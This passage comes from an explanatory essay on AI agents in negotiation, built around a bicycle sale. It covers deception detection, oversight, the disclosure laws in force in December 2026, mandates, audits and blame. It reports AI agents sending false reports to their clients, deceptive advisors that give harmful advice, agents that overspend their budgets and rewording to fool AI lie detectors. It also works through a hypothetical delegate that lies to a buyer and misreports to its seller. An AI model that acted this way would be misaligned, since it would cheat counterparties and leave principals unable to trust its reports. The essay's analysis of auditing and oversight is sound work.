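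AI writing may make lies even harder to detect. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) used Mafia, a party game in which a few players secretly work against the rest and must lie about it. An AI judge identified these players less often in transcripts of games played by AI agents than in transcripts of games played by people, though it beat chance on both. The paper concludes that AI agents are better liars. But they might instead sound more alike whether or not they are lying, which would also make their lies harder to detect.

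A seller can also test a lie before she sends it. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote statements to change how an AI lie detector classified them. If anyone can buy Tom's detector, Maya's drafter could keep rewording her false denial that the frame is cracked until the detector classifies it as truthful.

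### When your own assistant misleads you

Tom's own advisor could also mislead him. For instance, a marketplace that earns a commission on the sale price might give him a free advisor that nudges him to offer more. He has even less reason to suspect the advisor than to suspect Maya, because he thinks it is on his side.

In a master's thesis, *Agentic AI and its Roles in Corporate Negotiations*, Voo (2025) tested a deceptive AI assistant in a role play with 43 people. Some negotiated with an AI that played a human resources manager. Others negotiated in pairs, each person with an AI assistant. One assistant gave genuine help, while the other pretended to help and gave harmful advice. People with the harmful assistant reached agreement significantly less often and consistently failed to notice the deception.

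The experiment is very small. Voo reports a 95.7% agreement rate for people who negotiated with the AI manager, which fits 22 of 23 people. That would leave about 20 people in the pairs, so perhaps ten had the harmful assistant. Results from ten people can show that such deception is possible, but not how often it would succeed. The participants also had no particular reason to expect sabotage in a university study, though people using a shopping app probably don't expect it either.

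Other findings suggest the problem is real. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, agents gave their clients false reports without being told to, and in Project Deal people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Tom can't tell from bad results alone whether his advisor is disloyal, incompetent or unlucky.

He can check some of it, though, without judging whether the advisor sounds sincere. He knows that a similar bicycle costs $70 elsewhere, so he can ask the advisor what such bicycles sell for and see whether the answer is far off. He can put the same offer to an advisor from another company, which is unlikely to have the same motive to mislead him. If a delegate reports that Maya refused $50, he can look in the messages for the offer and her reply.

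### Which method still works

Checking facts is the method least affected when an AI writes the message, because the facts are the same whoever wrote it. It was already how people discovered most lies. Levine reports that outside the laboratory people usually discover a lie afterwards, through evidence or a confession, and very rarely by watching the speaker.

Questions are still useful if they lead to something Tom can check. Levine (2022), in *Content, context, cues, and demeanor in deception detection*, advises interviewers to ignore behavior, learn about the situation first, and then ask questions with answers they can verify. If Tom notices a rough patch of paint in the listing photo, he should ask whether anyone has ever repaired the frame before mentioning the patch. An honest seller will probably tell him about the welder. If the answer is "No, never", he can compare it with the photo.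 He still won't know whether Maya lied or her delegate guessed, but he will know not to rely on the answer.

A vaguer question could do harm. Levine describes a "probing effect", in which hearing someone questioned makes people more likely to believe that person but no more accurate at telling truth from lies. If Tom asks "Are you sure it's in good condition?", an AI can send a calm, friendly yes every time, and he may feel that he has checked.

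Tom also has to check facts that Maya's side doesn't control. An AI can write a service history as easily as a friendly message, so a document sent through the chat is weaker evidence than a call to a mechanic Tom found himself. Asking Maya in person on Saturday also helps, particularly if an AI has been answering for her, because she may not know what it told him. If her answers don't match the chat, that would be a good reason to look at the frame again before paying, though it wouldn't prove that she lied.

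Neither method helps Tom much with Maya's limit or a rival offer, so his best protection there is still a target price set beforehand. He should get the answer about the frame in writing even if he plans to inspect it, because he might miss the weld. If he finds the weld in the spring, he can point to the words "No, never" in the chat when he asks for his $60 back.

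## Overseeing negotiations that AI conducts or assists

Tom can look for a weld himself, but only other people can check what Maya told her delegate or whether it has reassured fifty other buyers in the same words. Oversight is the ability of principals, counterparties, providers and regulators to see what an AI intermediary does and to correct it. People can often do one but not the other. If Maya reads the messages only after the sale, she sees a false answer too late to stop it. Tom can stop the sale at any time by walking away, but he has no reason to if he believes the answer.

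### Who can see what

The provider is the company that runs the AI. In some sales it also runs the marketplace.

| Role | Principal sees | Counterparty sees | Provider sees | A regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Every draft, if she reads it | The messages she sends | Her request and the draft, but perhaps not her edits | The draft and the sent message, to tell who added a falsehood |
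| Advisor | The advice, but not what lies behind it | No trace of the advice | The advice, and what she tells it about the talks | Advice given to many users, to tell whether it favors someone else |
| Delegate | Its reports, and its messages if the provider shows them | Its messages to him, but not its instructions | Instructions, files, all messages and often the AI's private reasoning | The provider's records, or an investigator posing as a buyer |
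| Avatar | Her own face, and the altered one if the software displays it | The altered face or voice | Both versions, unless the software runs on her own device | Both versions of the same call |
| Mediator | Her own conversation with it, and its proposal | The same for his side | Both private conversations | Both private conversations |

The provider sees the most in nearly every row, and it is the only party that can notice a pattern. One "No, never" could be a slip, but a thousand from sellers whose files contain repair bills are a fault in the product. The provider can also fix the fault for every client at once, but it may have little reason to look, because sellers like agents that close sales. What the provider can see also puts clients at risk. A marketplace that stores Maya's $40 limit could use it against her the next time she sells something.

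Tom sees least and stands to lose most from a lie, so most proposals for oversight begin with telling him more.

### The argument for disclosure

The usual case for an AI label goes roughly like this:

1. Tom has an interest in knowing that he is dealing with an AI.
2. Without a label, he will falsely believe that he is dealing with Maya herself.
3. A label corrects that belief.
4. The law should make people correct false beliefs that they create about things that matter to others.
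5. So the law should require a label.

The first premise needs more support than it usually gets. People want to know, since they change their offers when they find out, but buyers might also change their offers if they knew a seller's religion, and that gives them no right to know it. In the group bargaining experiment, the AI label reduced players' earnings by about 18% although all of them were human, so people don't use the information only to judge conduct. Tom has better reasons to want the information. The friendly tone may not be Maya's, the answer about the frame may come from something that knows nothing about the bicycle, and he needs to know whether "yes, $52" binds her. These reasons are strong when Maya sends an AI delegate, weaker when she checks every draft, and absent when the AI only corrects her spelling.

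The second premise is less certain than it was a few years ago. In Dvorak and colleagues' study, the uninformed players correctly expected many partners to be using ChatGPT, so they had no false belief to correct. But as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) point out, people can know that chatbots and agents exist without recognizing one when they meet it. Tom may believe that four in ten sellers use a delegate and still assume that this seller is a person.

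A label can also replace one false belief with another. Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes how players in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues expected ChatGPT to be selfish and protected themselves, although it was usually cooperative except when returning money in the trust game. The label correctly identified who was deciding but led players to guess wrongly what it would decide. Similarly, a label on Maya's AI-drafted apology misleads Tom if it leads him to discount the apology when she is truly sorry.

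The fourth premise leaves out who pays for labeling. Suppose the law requires a label that costs a seller $3 on a sale like this one, which she can save by hiding her delegate. If the authorities catch one hidden delegate in a hundred, the fine has to be more than $300 to make hiding unprofitable. Nobody is likely to police bicycle sales that closely, so sellers who label their delegates would lose $3 each, while those who hide them would lose nothing. Even sellers who write everything themselves could lose a little, because buyers may not believe them when they say so, as happened in the emoji-counting experiment.

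This objection is about who has to add the label. If the provider must build it into the delegate, neither Maya nor a less scrupulous neighbor using the same product can gain by leaving it off. Sellers with delegates may still get lower offers than sellers who write their own messages, but the honest ones would no longer do worse than the dishonest ones. A determined seller can still copy the delegate's messages into her own account, but that takes some effort and at least gives her a chance to read them.

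### Four things a label could tell Tom

Tom learns very little from the label "This chat uses AI", because it is equally true of a spelling checker and of a delegate that can sell the bicycle while Maya sleeps. A more useful label would also give the AI's role. If Tom knows that a delegate writes the messages and that Maya may not read them, he knows to ask her about the frame again on Saturday. The label could also name the person the AI acts for, which matters when the marketplace has its own AI that Tom might confuse with Maya's. Finally, it could state what the AI is authorized to do. If the delegate can close the sale, its acceptance of $52 is a deal, but if Maya has to approve, Tom should keep looking at other bicycles until she does.

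The label should state that the delegate can make binding deals for Maya but omit the limits of that authority, since "authorized to sell from $40" would reveal her lowest price.

I don't expect the extra detail to win back much money, because Godazgar and colleagues found almost the same penalty whether they described the AI players as autonomous or as delegates that might be acting for someone. But the detail would prevent misunderstandings about things other than price, and telling Tom that Maya must approve the deal does her no harm if it is true.

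### The law in December 2026

The broadest rule is Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an amending regulation called the AI Omnibus came into force and postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary. The Omnibus barely changed Article 50. The one extension to Article 50's deadlines, now expired, gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to put machine-readable marks in their output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities handle most enforcement, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* (2026), but the EU's AI Office takes over where one company provides both the underlying model and the product built on it. That would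 probably include a bargaining agent sold by the company that trained its model.

The United States has no general federal rule of this kind. However, federal law against deceptive business practices can require disclosure when a chatbot's presence is unexpected and likely to affect what a consumer does, according to DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026). Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot laws*, counted eleven states that had passed laws on consumer chatbots by June 2026. These laws can differ widely, as they do in Maine and California.

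| Role | EU, Article 50 | Maine | California's bot law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafter | No notice to the counterparty if a person properly reviews and sends the text, though the provider must mark generated text | Probably not, since the consumer is dealing with a person | No, since a person sends the messages |
| Delegate | Yes. It must disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for | Yes, if a reasonable consumer could take it for a person | Only if its user intends to deceive in two ways |
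| Avatar | A label if a professional uses it and the result counts as a deep fake | Probably not, since a person is speaking | No, if a person runs the account |

The delegate is the clearest case under Article 50. The European Commission lists negotiating and concluding contracts among the tasks that make an AI agent subject to the rule, and it expects the agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it acts for. That covers two of the four items above. The guidelines give the delegation of authority as a reason for this disclosure, but they don't require the agent to tell Tom whether it can commit Maya to a deal. A vague word such as "assistant" isn't enough, nor is a line in the terms and conditions. One prominent notice before the conversation starts is usually enough, but the agent must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks.

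This rule binds providers, so it still protects Tom when Maya is a private seller with no duties of her own under the Act. It would also apply to the AI mediator that introduced itself to students as their mediator and admitted to being an AI only if they asked. The Act exempts systems made solely for research, but a company selling the same design in Europe would have to change the introduction.

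Whether Tom should be told about the drafter depends on what "properly" means. The guidelines exempt AI text that people have properly reviewed and sent, but they warn companies against using the mere possibility of human review to escape the rule. If Maya sends drafts unread, that reasoning suggests Tom should get a notice. The duty would fall on the drafter's provider, though, which can't easily tell whether she read them. The provider also has a separate duty to mark generated text, which applies here because turning "tell him 60, but nicely" into three warm sentences goes well beyond the grammar fixes that the guidelines exempt. But only software can read the mark, so Tom would have to suspect something and run a check.

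An avatar falls under the rules on deep fakes, which cover generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real or plausible people and would falsely appear authentic. The person who uses the software must label them, but only if the use is professional. Someone who regularly resells bicycles for money therefore has to label an avatar, while someone selling one old bicycle does not. It is unclear how much alteration makes a deep fake. The European Commission treats noise reduction and cosmetic adjustments as minor, but it counts a person's expressions and voice among the things that can be faked. Hiding a blemish probably doesn't create a deep fake, but turning a bored face into a sympathetic one seems to me to create one, because Maya is relying on the expression that the software changed.

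The same article covers software that infers emotions or intentions from a person's face or voice, so a company that used such a tool to guess whether a customer was bluffing would have to tell the customer. If Tom used one privately, he wouldn't have to tell Maya.

Maine's law, as reproduced in FindLaw's *Maine Revised Statutes Title 10. Commerce and Trade § 1500-DD*, forbids using a chatbot in trade with a consumer in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is a person, unless the consumer gets clear notice. Nobody has to prove intent to deceive. The law clearly covers the resale company's haggling bot, but it may not cover Maya's delegate, since it is doubtful that one private sale counts as trade.

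California's law covers private individuals as well as companies, but it is much harder to break. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the user must intend to mislead the other person about the bot's artificial identity, in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the message and bring about a sale. Maya hasn't broken this law if her delegate poses as her but writes only what is true, or if it denies the crack without her knowledge. According to LegiList's *AB 410* (2025), a summary of a bill on bot disclosure, a bot is an account whose posts all, or nearly all, come from something other than a person. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that the governor has since signed a law that goes further, requiring businesses with over $500 million in yearly revenue to disclose their customer service chatbots and to offer a human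 agent on request.

None of these laws would have kept Tom from being misled about the frame, because a delegate can introduce itself as an AI acting for Maya and then tell him that the frame never cracked.

### Mandates, check-ins and consent

A mandate is a written statement of what an agent may do for its principal. Maya could use one to instruct the delegate to ask $75, accept no less than $40, offer the child seat for $15, tell anyone who asks about damage that a welder repaired the frame last spring, and get her approval before closing.

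The best evidence for mandates comes from the die-roll experiments, where people who had to write out what the machine should report cheated far less than those who set a dial. A form that asks "Has anyone ever repaired it, and what should the agent say about that?" might have a similar effect on Maya, because she would have to type the lie herself. The experiments involved small sums and anonymous strangers, so the effect may not carry over, but such a form would cost almost nothing. It would also fit the kind of signed authorization that Anthropic reportedly considered.

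An agent can break a written limit, as the shopping agents that overspent their budgets did. A payment system can easily enforce a price limit by refusing any sale under $40, but it can't stop the agent from giving a false answer about a weld. The honesty terms in a mandate are useful mainly because someone can later compare them with what the agent wrote.

In the tests by Pan and colleagues, check-ins during the bargaining led to better deals but also more false reports to clients. Approval before closing is vulnerable to false reports too. Maya can veto a bad deal only if she knows that it is bad, and she usually learns about it from the agent that negotiated it.

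The obvious fix is an approval screen that the agent doesn't write. It would show Tom's last offer, the delegate's last offer and any question Tom asked about the bicycle, all copied from the log. In the nearest test, agents misreported about as often when the client could read the messages as when it couldn't. But a language model played the client, and the test measured whether visibility deters the agent. A person who sees "he refused to go higher" beside a message in which Tom goes higher may still notice the false report.

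### Keeping and reading the record

A useful record contains the mandate, the approvals, the messages to both sides and the files the agent opened. Tom needs his own copy of the messages, because otherwise he depends on Maya's provider to keep an accurate one. The agent's files and private reasoning will normally stay with the provider, since they contain Maya's limit.

Someone then has to read the record. Pan and colleagues used an AI judge to check each report against the history of the negotiation and look for important alternatives that the agent had left out, but the judge's verdicts are themselves open to doubt. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individuals, doesn't need an AI judge. Its clients are invented and have distinctive secrets, and its opponents follow fixed rules, so a program can check whether an agent kept its duties. Its central finding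 is that an agent can reach an agreement without representing its client faithfully. Real clients' secrets are harder to search for, because an agent can reveal them in a paraphrase.

The rarer the offense, the more transcripts an auditor must read to find it. In the tests by Pan and colleagues, agents with an active client misled the other side in 5.5% of negotiations. At that rate, an auditor who read 20 random transcripts would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one case, and reading 50 would raise the chance to about 94%. If agents denied a known defect in one of every thousand sales, the auditor would need about 3,000 transcripts to be 95% sure of finding one case. Reading that many requires a program, but a person can check the transcripts it flags.

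### An audit of Maya's delegate

Suppose Maya signs the mandate above and the delegate reports, "Sold to Tom for $60. He refused to go higher." She approves. The price looks good because it is well over her limit and $5 above the even split. Then her provider happens to pick this sale for an audit.

| Question | Where the auditor looks | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the price respect the mandate? | The mandate and the final price | Yes, $60 is above $40 |
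| Did the delegate disclose what it was and for whom it acted? | Its first message to Tom | Yes |
| Did it tell Tom the truth about the frame? | Its answer and the mandate | No, it answered "No, never" although the mandate mentions the weld |
| Did it make the offers that Maya authorized? | The mandate and its offers | No, it never mentioned the child seat |
| Did it report truthfully to Maya? | Its report and Tom's last messages | No, Tom had written that he would pay more for a bicycle with a seat |

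The final price is enough to answer only the first question. A seller who checks only the results would keep using this delegate and lose money on the seat every time. If the sale had included the seat and the price had been $72, Maya would have been $12 better off than she was at $60, and Tom would have been $3 better off than he thought he was at $60.

The provider might not detect the false answer from later results either. Say Tom paid $60 because the delegate lied, but would have paid $50 if he had known about the weld. If he finds the weld and cancels, Maya refunds him and sells the bicycle to the shop for $40. If the chance of that is *c*, the lie earns her 60 − 20*c* dollars on average, which is more than $50 as long as *c* is below one half. Most buyers of secondhand bicycles never strip the paint, so a provider that tracked only prices and refunds could conclude that the lying delegate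 was its best one.

If the mandate didn't mention the weld, the auditor would instead check whether the delegate had opened the welder's invoice before it answered. If it had, the answer looks like deception. If it had no information, it guessed, and the provider needs to know how often it guesses. The provider could find out by running the same sale many times with two sets of files that differ only in the invoice. A delegate that answers "No, never" equally often in both is reassuring buyers without regard to the facts.

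### Where the blame goes

When a negotiation through AI goes badly, people have to decide whom to blame. Hohenstein and Jung (2020) studied this question with smart replies in *AI as a moral crumple zone*. Their title borrows a term that the researcher Madeleine Elish used for the way people put too much responsibility for an automated system's failure on the nearest human, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Hohenstein and Jung found the reverse. According to Inverse's *A.I. is about to put a whole new spin on virtual communication*, the study involved 113 students, who shifted some of the responsibility from their human partner to the AI when a conversation went badly.

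Placing some of the blame on the AI could be good for a relationship. If a suggested reply made Maya sound rude, Tom is right to blame the suggestion a little. But the same habit does harm if she used an AI delegate to avoid lying to him herself. She would feel less responsible because she didn't lie to him directly, and he would also blame her less because an AI was involved.

The finding may not carry over to a sale. The students were conversing and had no money at stake, and other studies of blame have produced conflicting results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites one in which people judged an AI's act more wrong but did not extend that judgment to the company, programmers or users behind it. In another, people blamed a human, a group and an AI-driven robot about equally. Studies of automated driving have found both more and less blame for the machine.

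When jurors blame an AI, the victim can end up with less compensation. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the researchers remove the AI as an option. If Tom loses $60, jurors put 40% of the fault on the AI delegate, and everyone pays only their own share, Tom gets $36 because the delegate has no money.

Legislators and regulators have started to close this gap. California's *AB 316* bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that it caused the harm autonomously. But to win a fraud claim, Tom would still have to show that Maya knew the answer was false, and she may never have read it. British consumer guidance goes further for businesses. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that the competition regulator holds a business responsible for its AI agent as it would for an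 employee, even if another company designed the agent.

If the employee rule applied to private sellers, Maya would no longer have a reason to avoid reading her delegate's messages. Tom could claim his money from her whether or not she knew about the false answer, just as he can already cancel the sale over an innocent misstatement. The rule would be harsh on a seller who told her delegate the truth, unless she could recover the money from the provider. If the record shows that her mandate mentioned the weld, the false answer is the provider's fault and the provider should repay her. Otherwise, she should bear the $60 refund herself.
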